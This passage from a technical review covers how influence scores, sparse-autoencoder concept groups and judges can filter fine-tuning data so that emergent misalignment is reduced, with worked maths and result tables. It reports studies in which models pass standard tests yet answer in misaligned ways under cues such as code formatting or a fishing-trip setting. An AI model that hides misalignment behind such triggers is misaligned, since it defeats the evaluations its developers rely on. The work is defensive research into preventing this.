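Attribution is more useful when some bad examples do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues compared the attribution method EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful text, on an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a good one), while EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.917. Yet when they retrained models on the filtered data, filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at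 least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. In a dataset that contained only bad advice, where telling good from bad is no help, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, while removing the fifth that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%.

The choice of score depends mainly on how closely the training data resemble the behaviour of concern. If the resemblance is close, the vector filter is hard to beat for the compute it uses. It also gave the best overall result in Kowal and colleagues' only test on ordinary chat data. If harm might come from material that looks unrelated, such as code or arithmetic, the results for Qwen suggest that computing gradients is worth the extra compute.

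## Grouping examples by shared features

Once every training example has a score, the next step is to sort the examples into concept groups, one for each SAE feature. Kowal and colleagues counted a feature as active on an example if its strength was above 0.1, and added up the scores of each group's members to get the group's influence:

$$G_k = \{\, i : s_k(i) > 0.1 \,\}, \qquad I(G_k) = \sum_{i \in G_k} I(z_i)$$

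Here $s_k(i)$ is the strength of feature $k$ on example $i$, and $I(z_i)$ is the example's influence, calculated with either Concept Influence or a standard influence function. Most examples probably belong to several groups, and each adds its full influence to every group it belongs to. An answer contains many tokens, each with its own feature strengths, and Kowal and colleagues do not explain how they combined these strengths. If one token above the threshold is enough, a single mention of slavery puts a long answer in the slavery group, whereas requiring the average strength to exceed the threshold would limit the group to answers that discuss slavery throughout.

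The SAE came from Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs, and was for layer 20 of a Gemma model, although the model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B. Kowal and colleagues call the Gemma model "Gemma-3-9B Instruct" and cite the Gemma 3 report, but Gemma 3 has no 9B version. They most likely meant Gemma 2 9B, which has public SAEs for every layer, according to Minegishi and colleagues.

Using another model's SAE is reasonable because it is only needed to sort texts into groups, and it avoids training a new SAE for every model. But the features then reflect Gemma's representations, so the groups will not separate two kinds of text that Qwen represents differently and Gemma represents alike. Qwen affects only how the groups rank, because the scores still come from it. Kowal and colleagues chose SAEs for convenience and do not claim they are the best tool. Clustering the activations directly, or clustering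 text embeddings, would also produce groups.

### The groups behind one violent answer

Kowal and colleagues describe groups only for the revenge question discussed earlier. For that question, standard influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Under Concept Influence, the top group concerned slavery and race relations, and others near the top covered topics such as apocalyptic themes, criticism of society, conspiracy theories and criminality.

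A standard influence function traces the probability of every word in the answer, so groups about law are unsurprising, though the culinary one is harder to explain. The Concept Influence groups fit the planted data well. The bad answers in the opinions dataset invent leaked documents and government statistics, and one calls for restrictions on Muslim immigration. This fit is reassuring, but anyone who read a few dozen of the answers could have listed the same subjects. Data whose harmful subjects nobody knew in advance would be a harder test.

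Harmless examples with almost no influence add almost nothing to a group's total, but they are still members, and a filter that removes the group will delete them. Kowal and colleagues found that nearly all the influence of these groups came from the bad half of the data, but this does not establish their conclusion that the features were active almost exclusively on bad examples.

Kowal and colleagues report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under standard influence functions. This is weak evidence, because the two scores measure different quantities. A standard influence function estimates a change in the log-probability of an answer, while Concept Influence estimates a change in $v \cdot a$, the strength of the concept. Doubling the length of $v$ doubles every Concept Influence score without changing the ranking, so the ratio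 between the two methods depends on the length of $v$. A fairer comparison would divide each method's top score by the typical size of its group scores. Kowal and colleagues also retrained without the top groups, which avoids the problem of units.

### What a sum of scores leaves out

Adding up scores in this way is exact only for very small changes in how much the examples count. Deleting one example among thousands is close to such a change, but deleting a quarter of the dataset is not.

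Suppose ten examples train a single weight $\theta$, and each has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - c)^2$, which pulls $\theta$ towards a target $c$. Five bad examples have the target 1 and five good ones have the target 0, so training settles at 0.5. An influence function predicts that deleting one bad example lowers the weight by 0.05, and the true drop is 0.056. Adding up the predictions for all five bad examples gives a drop of 0.25, but deleting them all lowers the weight by 0.5, because only the good examples remain. Each bad example seems to matter little because the other four also pull the weight towards 1.

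Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, analysed this gap with a more accurate estimate, a single step of Newton's method. For a deleted group $G$, it predicts a shift in the weights of

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(H - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in G} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of example $i$'s loss. The plain sum uses the full $H$, as if the deleted examples still held the weights in place. In the toy case, deleting half the examples halves the curvature, which doubles the shift from 0.25 to the correct 0.5. The plain sum does worst when few of the remaining examples bear on the same direction as the deleted ones. If a set of identical examples supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction, the sum is too small by a factor of ten.

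Koh and colleagues then tested the plain sum on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters, and some consisted of examples with especially high or low influence. The sums were usually too small, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This is encouraging because filtering requires only the ranking, but the result is not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial groups for which the sum had the opposite sign to the Newton estimate, and they left neural networks as an open question.

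*Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) tests a neural network as well as a logistic regression. Its formula multiplies the summed scores by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data, because the remaining examples gain weight when the group is removed. It also adds a term for groups whose average curvature differs from that of the dataset. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, with half the data removed, the new formula improved the correlation with the true effects by over 55%. In a network with two hidden layers, the true effects were much larger than both the old and new estimates. Neither study used a language model, so it is uncertain how well summed scores rank groups in one.

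The behaviour that the developer measures can also respond unevenly to changes in the weights. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) extends the estimate of this behaviour, $\varphi$, to second order, which adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. With $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, the predicted effect of deletion becomes

$$\Delta\varphi \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} \nabla_\theta\varphi^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in G} u_i^\top\, \nabla^2_\theta\varphi\; u_j$$

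For ten near-duplicates, the first term is ten times as large as for one example, and the second, pairwise term is a hundred times as large. The pairwise term matters most for tight clusters of similar examples, which SAE features tend to collect. In Concept Influence, $\varphi$ is the concept's strength, which is not a linear function of the model's weights, so the pairwise term is generally not zero.

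Summing influence scores also favours large groups. A thousand examples with an influence of 0.01 each total 10, while twenty examples with 0.4 each total 8. A filter that starts with the larger group deletes fifty times as much data for a quarter more influence. When Koh and colleagues grouped examples by the rule that had labelled them, a group's influence increased with the number of examples but not with the rule's accuracy. Similarly, a feature for political questions in general could outrank a feature for dehumanising language because it covers more examples. Ranking by the average score would avoid this but put groups with one or two extreme members at the top.

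### Filtering by closeness to toxic features

Minegishi and colleagues also used an SAE to choose what to delete, but they ranked examples individually instead of grouping them. Their method relies on the overlap between feature directions described earlier, which causes what they call gradient spillover. If a feature for insecure code and a toxic feature have directions of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, strengthening the first by 10 strengthens the second by 2. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features end up close together if their subjects often appear together in the original training data, though they did not test this explanation on that data. For instance, people who discuss careless file permissions on internet forums may also swear a lot.

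The spillover argument depends on an SAE using the same vector to measure a feature's strength and to rebuild the activation. Most SAEs use separate vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) calculated the inner product of the two vectors for each feature and found that the values form two clusters in all modern designs. Many are near 1, but a substantial fraction are near 0, which means that the two vectors are almost perpendicular. For these features, closeness between decoder directions is a poor guide to how the measured strength will change.

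To find toxic features, Minegishi and colleagues labelled texts with toxicity scores of 0.9 or above as toxic and those with scores of 0.1 or below as non-toxic. They then kept the 100 features whose activity had the highest correlation with the toxic label. They found features for insecure and secure code in the same way, using snippets that differ mainly in file permissions. The insecure snippets open a file to every user, while the secure ones restrict it to its owner. To compare two sets of features, they averaged the highest cosine similarities between them.

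As a check, they looked at which words each set of features makes more likely. The insecure-code features made tokens such as "AccessFile" and "sendFile" more likely, and the toxic features did the same for swear words. The toxic set is an odd match for emergent misalignment, because a model can recommend fraud without swearing, and the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o responds to morally dubious characters.

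The similarities and the numbers of misaligned answers for five models were as follows.

| Model | Similarity of secure-code features to toxic ones | Similarity of insecure-code features to toxic ones | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
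| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the features for insecure code are closer to the toxic features than those for secure code are. Within the Gemma family, both this similarity and misalignment fall as the models get larger. The similarity for secure code stays about the same, so the fall in similarity for insecure code is probably not just a side effect of larger models having more dimensions.

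The pattern doesn't hold outside the Gemma models. Llama is an exception, and so is gpt-oss, which has a lower similarity than Gemma 2 9B but gave more misaligned answers. Across all five models, the rank correlation between similarity and misaligned answers after training on insecure code is only 0.3. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements, because the SAEs come from different developers and differ in size and training data. But spillover also doesn't explain why Gemma 2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, since the features of secure code are hardly closer to the toxic ones in that model than in the others.

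Bad advice also gives mixed support. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.254 for wrong health advice, 0.270 for career advice and 0.280 for legal advice, all higher than for insecure code. Bad advice also produced far more misaligned answers than code did, with 297 for health, 419 for career and 347 for legal, but legal advice should have produced the most because its similarity was highest. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, bad advice produced more misaligned answers than in the 2B model in all three fields, including 546 for health. Misalignment from code, by contrast, declined with model size. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not move features closer together or further apart to test whether this changed misalignment.

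The filtering test mentioned earlier scored each example in a mixed pool of secure and insecure code by the cosine similarity between the example's activation and the toxic decoder direction. This is close to vector filter, but it uses an SAE direction instead of the persona vector and ignores differences in the activations' length. The paper does not report the size of the pool.

| Training data for Gemma 2 2B | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
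|---|---|---|
| Whole mixed pool | 87 | 1.7045 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.7657 |
| Removal by a language model judge | 59 | 1.8195 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.7601 |

The drop from 87 to 57 is the 34.5% reduction given earlier. The paper's abstract describes the misalignment as "comparable or slightly lower" than with the judge, while the introduction calls the SAE method more effective. The abstract is more accurate, since a difference of two answers could easily be chance. The judge was also told to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written. A judge that looked for security holes might have done better.

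Neither method had much room to improve. The same model gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code alone, so even a filter that removed every insecure example might not get below that. The SAE method may still have left a lot of insecure code in the data. Measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, the model predicted insecure code about as well after SAE filtering as after random removal, which would leave about half of the insecure code in place. Perhaps the SAE filter removed the most harmful insecure examples and kept the rest. Minegishi and colleagues do not report what share of the deleted examples were insecure, which would help to settle this. In Gemma 2 9B, misaligned answers fell from 62 to 27 with the SAE method and to 53 with random removal, and there was no comparison with a judge.

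### Split, mixed and unstable features

The quality of concept groups depends on the features that define them. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe two common faults in ordinary SAEs: one concept may be spread over several features, and one feature may respond to several unrelated concepts. They trained an SAE on GPT-2, an early language model, and tested whether any single feature captured one of six biographical facts, such as a person's university. For each fact, they compared how much the two most informative features revealed about it, and found no difference for any of the six.

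A filter that ranks groups by their total influence can miss a concept that the SAE splits across several features. If 300 contemptuous answers activate one feature, their influence is counted together, but if they are divided among three features, each group has about a third of the total and may rank below a large group of harmless examples. If the SAE has no feature for contempt, the answers are scattered across groups based on their subjects, and no ranking of groups can isolate them.

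Yang and colleagues address this problem by reserving one feature for each concept on a list and training it with labelled examples. In GPT-2, replacing one reserved feature with another changed the model's answer as intended 94.8% of the time. But the method requires a list of concepts and labels for each, and a developer who has those for the harmful concept could train an ordinary classifier to find the bad examples.

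A filter deletes too much when it relies on a feature that mixes concepts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found a feature in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that responds both to requests for conspiracy stories, such as Holocaust denial, and to requests for corporate email subject lines. Deleting the examples grouped under this feature would remove both kinds of request. They selected 75 of an SAE's 12,288 features, all 75 of which differed in activity between harmful and harmless prompts, and used them to predict whether the model would refuse a request. Six of the ten features with the most weight in one version of this prediction were labelled as mixed, weak or lacking a coherent theme.

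The choice of firing threshold is also arbitrary. Units of feature strength vary between SAEs, so a threshold of 0.1 may be strict for one and lax for another. A yes-or-no rule also discards information about how strongly a feature fires. One feature that Habibi and colleagues studied responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Llama refused 36.9% of prompts on which the feature's strength was between 0.5 and 1, and 26.7% of those on which it was above 1. A threshold of 0.1 would treat all of these prompts alike. Weighting each member's influence by the feature's strength would preserve the difference, but would make the boundaries between groups less clear.

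When groups overlap, deleting one can make another's score out of date. Suppose a conspiracy group and a politics group have 100 members each and share 80. Deleting the conspiracy group leaves only 20 members in the politics group, and most of its original score may have come from the deleted examples. Adding up the remaining examples' scores after each deletion would take almost no compute, but Kowal and colleagues don't describe doing this.

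The groups also depend on chance. Brzozowski and Chung note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn quite different features. In a standard SAE with 4,096 features, about 20% never became active. Their SAE design forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. In a 160-million-parameter model and in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced inactive features to almost none and made separately trained SAEs more alike. Nobody seems to have tried it for data filtering. With ordinary SAEs, a developer could group the data using two separately trained SAEs and be wary of any group that only one of them produces.

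### Training pairs with unintended effects

Even a perfect feature describes what an example contains, and training on the example may change something else. Habibi and colleagues looked for such cases among 200 training pairs, of which 100 were refusals of harmful requests and 100 were helpful answers to harmless ones. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts how likely Llama is to begin its answer with "I can't" from the strengths of the 75 features:

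$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ holds the feature strengths on several thousand prompts, $Y$ holds the log-probabilities of "I can't", and $\lambda$ keeps the weights $W$ from growing too large. The model was then trained for one step on a single pair, and the measured changes in $X$ and $Y$ were used to calculate the change in $W$. This shows which features become more closely tied to refusal after training on the pair.

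One pair was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Compared with other pairs, it had its most unusual effect on the feature for violent scenes, as one would hope. But it also tied the feature for religious and ethnic groups more closely to refusal, and moved a feature for copyright questions towards compliance. Another pair was a refusal to answer a question about sexual anatomy, and its largest effect was to tie refusal to a feature for ordinary requests for information. Grouping by SAE features would probably put that pair under sexual content, where a developer who wanted to stop the model refusing harmless questions would have little reason to look. Influence scores can still identify such a pair, because they estimate its effect, but only if the developer measures influence on the right behaviour. If the pair is in a large group, its score could also be hard to notice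 in the group's total.

The linear formula only roughly predicts the model's behaviour. On held-out harmful prompts, it predicted refusals with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues nonetheless used it to clean the 200 pairs, removing individual examples whose main effects were on unintended features. They then fine-tuned Llama on the rest and had a judge grade its answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. An answer counted as correct if it refused a harmful prompt or complied with a harmless one.

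| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Share of refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Pairs removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review of the flagged pairs led to nine more correct answers out of 200 than training on all 200 pairs, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The automatic rule led to one more correct answer. Habibi and colleagues trained each version only once and did not compare the filters with random removal. The two filters also left datasets of different sizes with different proportions of refusals, and a higher proportion of helpful answers in the remaining data could by itself make a model refuse less.

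## Deciding how much to remove

Once the groups are ranked by influence, the developer deletes them starting with the most influential and has to decide where to stop. Deleting too few may leave enough bad examples to cause misalignment, while deleting too many wastes good data.

There is no obvious score at which to stop removing data, at least when scoring single examples. Paulo and colleagues ranked several thousand pieces of bad career advice by influence, divided the ranking into ten equal bins, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on each bin alone. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential bin and about 20 points lower for the least influential. From the most to the least influential bin, the rate fell gradually, though not at every step.

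### Coverage, precision and recall

Let $n$ be the number of examples in the dataset, $B$ the set of bad ones and $R$ the set that the filter removes. When the filter removes $K$ whole concept groups, $R = G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_K$, and

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|R|}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Write $c$ for coverage, $p$ for precision and $b$ for the share of the whole dataset that is bad. Then recall equals $pc/b$. For a fixed amount of removal, precision and recall therefore rise and fall together, and they pull apart only when filters remove different amounts. Random removal has an expected precision of $b$ and an expected recall of $c$. The bad share of the data that remains is

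$$b' = \frac{b - pc}{1 - c}$$

This is lower than $b$ only if $p$ is higher than $b$. If half of a dataset is bad, deleting a group that is 40% bad removes some bad examples but leaves a higher share of bad examples in the remaining data.

Suppose a dataset has 100 training examples, 50 of them bad, and three concept groups. The politics group has 40 examples (28 bad), the conspiracy group has 20 (18 bad), and the crime group has 10 (9 bad). The politics and conspiracy groups share 15 examples (14 bad), and the crime group overlaps with neither.

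| Groups removed | Examples removed | Bad examples removed | Precision | Recall | Bad share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 20 | 18 | 90% | 36% | 40% |
| Politics | 40 | 28 | 70% | 56% | 37% |
| Conspiracy and crime | 30 | 27 | 90% | 54% | 33% |
| Politics and conspiracy | 45 | 32 | 71% | 64% | 33% |
| All three | 55 | 41 | 75% | 82% | 20% |

The broad politics group has the highest recall of any single group, but filtering it out also removes 12 good examples. Filtering out conspiracy and crime instead catches one fewer bad example but removes only three good ones, so the remaining data are cleaner.

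Because groups overlap, both precision and influence scores need recalculating after each deletion. For example, after the politics group is deleted, deleting the conspiracy group removes only five more examples, four bad and one good.

Removing whole groups also makes it hard to hit a target exactly. If the target is 30% of the data and the top-ranked group, politics, makes up 40%, the filter removes 40%. Two ranking methods can overshoot by different amounts, so a fair comparison uses the share of data that each actually removed.

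### The one direct test of removing whole concepts

Kowal and colleagues tested concept removal on Qwen2.5-7B and their half-bad dataset of extreme opinions. They ranked the concept groups by Concept Influence and, separately, by standard influence functions. They deleted whole groups from the top of each ranking until they had removed at least a set share of the dataset, starting at 1% and rising in steps of ten percentage points. They then fine-tuned Qwen again on the remaining data and had the judge grade how evil its answers were. As in their tests on single examples, they also deleted groups from the bottom of each ranking.

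Concept Influence did better in both directions, and the difference was largest when between 25 and 80% of the examples had been removed. Kowal and colleagues plot the evil scores but do not state the size of the difference. They offer coverage and precision as possible explanations. For coverage, the top 20% of groups contained about 70% of the examples under Concept Influence, but about 50% under influence functions. Concept Influence was also more precise, mainly after half of the examples had been removed. They suggest that it filters better because it concentrates influence in fewer groups with related meanings.

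However, high coverage is not an advantage in itself. Only half of this dataset is bad, so a filter that removes 70% of it must delete many good examples, and its precision cannot exceed 71%. If it removes 80%, the maximum precision is 62.5%. The coverage result may partly reflect group size, since adding up scores favours large groups. In practice, high coverage helps because the developer has fewer groups to inspect before removing a given amount of data.

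Precision doesn't explain the whole result either. The two methods' evil scores differed most once at least 25% of the data was removed, but their precision differed little until about 50%. Between those points, the methods removed similar numbers of bad examples but produced models with different evil scores. Concept Influence may have removed the more damaging examples, which would fit Kowal and colleagues' observation that some bad examples in these datasets do much more harm than others.

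The experiment supports using Concept Influence to rank groups. It provides much less support for removing groups rather than single examples, because Kowal and colleagues do not compare the two with the same number of examples removed, and they describe no random-removal baseline for the test. They write that filtering by cluster "may be more robust and interpretable" than filtering by example, and leave better methods for scoring groups to future work.

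The dataset probably helped too, because its bad answers share recognisable subjects and resemble the behaviour under test. In the maths dataset, right and wrong solutions to the same problem would mostly activate the same features for arithmetic and word problems, so deleting groups might remove nearly as many good examples as bad ones. Results from one model and one dataset can't establish how often that happens.

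High precision is also easy to reach when half the dataset is bad. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of bad examples and 10% of good ones. If 5,000 of 10,000 examples are bad, the feature's group contains 3,000 bad examples and 500 good ones, for a precision of 86%. If only 200 are bad, the group contains 120 bad examples and 980 good ones, for a precision of 11%. Deleting the group would still lower the bad share of the dataset from 2% to 0.9%, but it would remove about eight good examples for every bad one. The second case is closer to ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues estimate that about 2 to 3% of OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat conversations, is toxic.

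### How much bad data is too much

If half of a 10,000-example dataset is bad and a filter removes 3,000 examples at 80% precision, it removes 2,400 bad examples and leaves 2,600, so 37% of the remaining 7,000 are bad. At 60% precision, it leaves 3,200 bad examples, or 46%. Even a perfect filter would leave 2,000, or 29%, because the dataset contains 5,000 bad examples and the filter removes only 3,000.

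To reduce the bad share to 25%, the developer would have to remove 33% of the data at perfect precision, 45% at 80% precision, or 71% at 60%. In practice the developer may need to remove more, because precision tends to drop as the cut extends down the ranking.

Whether 25% would be low enough depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found thresholds for GPT-4o of about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. If the health threshold applied, none of the 3,000-example cuts above would prevent misalignment, whereas the half-bad dataset would need no filtering under the code threshold. Qwen's very low evil score after training on half-insecure code is consistent with the code threshold.

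These thresholds vary even for the same model. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 examples. Their plots show noticeable misalignment from health, legal and financial advice only when more than 75% of the advice was incorrect, and none from code at any mixture they tried. Yet they warn in their conclusion that alignment can deteriorate badly once 10 to 25% of the data is wrong. The study deserves little weight because this warning is hard to reconcile with the plots.

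The test questions also affect the threshold. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about whether mixing in good data prevents misalignment. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, no single property of the added data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the evaluation, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment.

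A more serious problem is that a model can pass the usual test and still be misaligned in situations that resemble its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. On the standard questions, misalignment rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but instructed the models to format their answers as Python strings.

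| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with the instruction | GPT-4.1, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o's misalignment rate was less than three percentage points lower when insecure code made up 20% of the training data than when it made up 90%. Some misalignment remained even in models trained on 5% insecure code. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share increased further.

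The cue can also be a subject. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Wang and colleagues found their thresholds using general questions, so those thresholds do not mark safe levels of bad data. Developers can use the descriptions of concept groups to choose subjects for the test prompts. After deleting a conspiracy group, for example, they could ask the new model about elections and vaccines.

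The effect of filtering depends on which bad examples remain as well as on the bad share, which has so far served as a proxy for the amount of harm in the data. Paulo and colleagues' career-advice dataset contained only bad advice, so every filtered version was still 100% bad. Yet removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate, as described earlier, and removing the least influential fifth raised it from 45% to almost 55%.

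Very few bad examples are enough to cause misalignment when there are no good ones to dilute them. In the same study, training on a random 5% of the dataset, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so randomly removing 95% would not have reduced misalignment. Training on 1% caused little misalignment, but when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% to keep the number of training updates constant, the misalignment rate reached most of the level seen with the full dataset. The choice of examples made a large difference here too, with different selections of 5% producing misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%.

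### The risky-finance test

Counting bad examples is also not enough in the planted-data test mentioned earlier, where a language model judge did best at filtering single examples. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chat conversations. Each method ranked all 12,000, and the researchers deleted its top 6,000 and retrained. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight standard questions.

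Two of the methods use activations. The activation method measures how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, and gives high scores to training examples on which the activations changed in the same direction. The other uses a probe, which the researchers trained on artificial answers with and without the behaviour. "Source labels" means deleting exactly the examples known to come from the finance dataset.

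| Filter for single examples | Bad examples removed | Good examples removed | Recall | Bad share of the rest | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 50.0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.15% |
| Activation | 4,058 | 1,942 | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.65% |
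| Language model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.00% |
| Source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Precision and recall are the same here because the number of deleted examples equals the number of bad ones. Random removal lowered the misalignment rate by almost five points while barely changing the share of bad examples, so part of the improvement from every other method probably comes from training on half as much data. EK-FAC lowered the rate by less than two points more than random removal did, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 800 answers.

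The activation method found 191 fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, yet filtering with it led to about half the misalignment rate. The difference in rates is probably too large to come from answer sampling alone, though differences between training runs may explain some of it. The activation method may have caught more of the examples that cause misalignment, while EK-FAC caught more that merely belong to the finance dataset. Label precision is a useful check on a filter but a poor substitute for retraining, as the earlier comparison of WildGuard with EK-FAC also suggests.

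This test was easy for the judge because the bad examples were all about money and the good ones were general conversation, so subject alone would separate most of them. A concept group for financial advice might have worked well for the same reason. The judge's cut also left 163 bad examples in the data, so the model could still behave badly on questions about investments, even though its misalignment rate on eight general questions was zero.

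### Choosing what to cut

A language model judge is the best first choice if a careful reader could recognise a bad example by reading it. It needs no concept direction, SAE or access to the model's internals, and it lets you delete the bad examples in a subject while keeping the good ones. The cost is usually manageable. Goodfire paid about $500 to have a judge score 378,000 training pairs, though running a probe over the same data cost about $30 in compute. The judge and a gradient-based method both reduced the harmful behaviour more than the probe did when Goodfire removed the least data, but the probe did better than both when it removed the most. A judge is less useful when all the data look equally bad, or when the damage comes from examples that look harmless.

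In those cases, it makes more sense to rank individual examples by influence. Removing examples individually also suits data in which only a small share of the examples is bad, or the bad ones are scattered across many subjects, because whole groups would then contain mostly good examples.

Cutting by concept is reasonable when a group is mostly bad and the developer can do without its good members. A developer who reads 50 random members of a group and finds 40 bad ones can estimate its precision at 80%, give or take about 11 points. Reading these samples takes little work if a few groups cover most of the planned cut. Checking what the good members teach is also useful. Losing some neutral answers about elections may not matter for a coding assistant, but the same cut could damage a model for journalists.

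The unit of removal should also match how widely the trait spreads through the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) recommend removing whole examples for concepts such as harmful answers, and single tokens for concepts that affect only a few words. They planted five traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, in 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that removing tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. A concept group is larger than a single example, so removing one may suit a trait that affects many answers on a subject, but they did not test this.

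Examples can also be grouped without an SAE, for instance by the model that wrote them. The answers in Goodfire's data came from 20 language models. The researchers counted how many of each model's preferred answers were in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then deleted every pair with an answer from any of the four models with the most. This cut the harmful behaviour by 84%, compared with 63% for deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring single pairs. Much of the extra reduction may come from deleting more data. If all 20 models contributed equally, removing four would delete about 37% of the pairs, whereas the single-example filter deleted 8%.

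Developers can also combine the two approaches, using concept groups to choose which examples to check and single-example scores or a judge to decide which of those to delete. In the example with 100 training examples, deleting the politics and conspiracy groups would remove 32 bad examples and 13 good ones. A judge that read only those 45 examples and labelled them all correctly would remove the same 32 bad examples but keep the 13 good ones, so 26% of the remaining data would be bad instead of 33%.

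## Retraining to check the effect

Influence scores estimate the effect of tiny changes to the training data, but a filter deletes hundreds or thousands of examples at once. To find out what effect those examples had, researchers fine-tune the original model again without them and measure its behaviour.

### How well scores predict retraining

Researchers usually check an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record an output such as the loss on a test text. They also add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, so a perfect method would score 1.

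*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) compared four methods this way, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC, which traces each example's effect backwards through every step of training, scored 0.983. EK-FAC takes less compute because it uses only the final weights, but it scored 0.257.

A correlation of 0.257 sounds too low for filtering, but a filter removes the top of the ranking, where the signal is much stronger than in a random subset. Suppose the true influences of $n$ examples follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that they simply add up. From one random selection of $k$ examples to another, the total influence typically varies by

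$$\sigma\sqrt{k\,(1-k/n)}$$

Scores can identify a damaging fifth of a dataset even when they correlate only weakly with the examples' true influences. If the correlation is $r$, the total influence of the highest-scoring fifth exceeds the average for a random fifth by about $1.4\,r\,\sigma k$, where $k$ is the number of examples in that fifth and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true influences. With 5,900 examples, the total for a random fifth varies by about $31\sigma$. Selecting by score shifts the total by about $425\sigma$ when $r$ is 0.257, or 14 times as much.

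The calculation cannot convert that shift into percentage points of misalignment. It also assumes that the effects of single examples add up, an assumption that Quirke and colleagues say all four methods share. Retraining measures the change in misalignment directly and tests that assumption.

### What to compare

A single model trained on filtered data says little by itself. A sound test trains several models that differ only in their data.

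| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | Gives the starting misalignment rate |
| Full dataset minus random examples | Shows the effect of having less data |
| Full dataset minus the most influential examples | Shows the effect of the filter |
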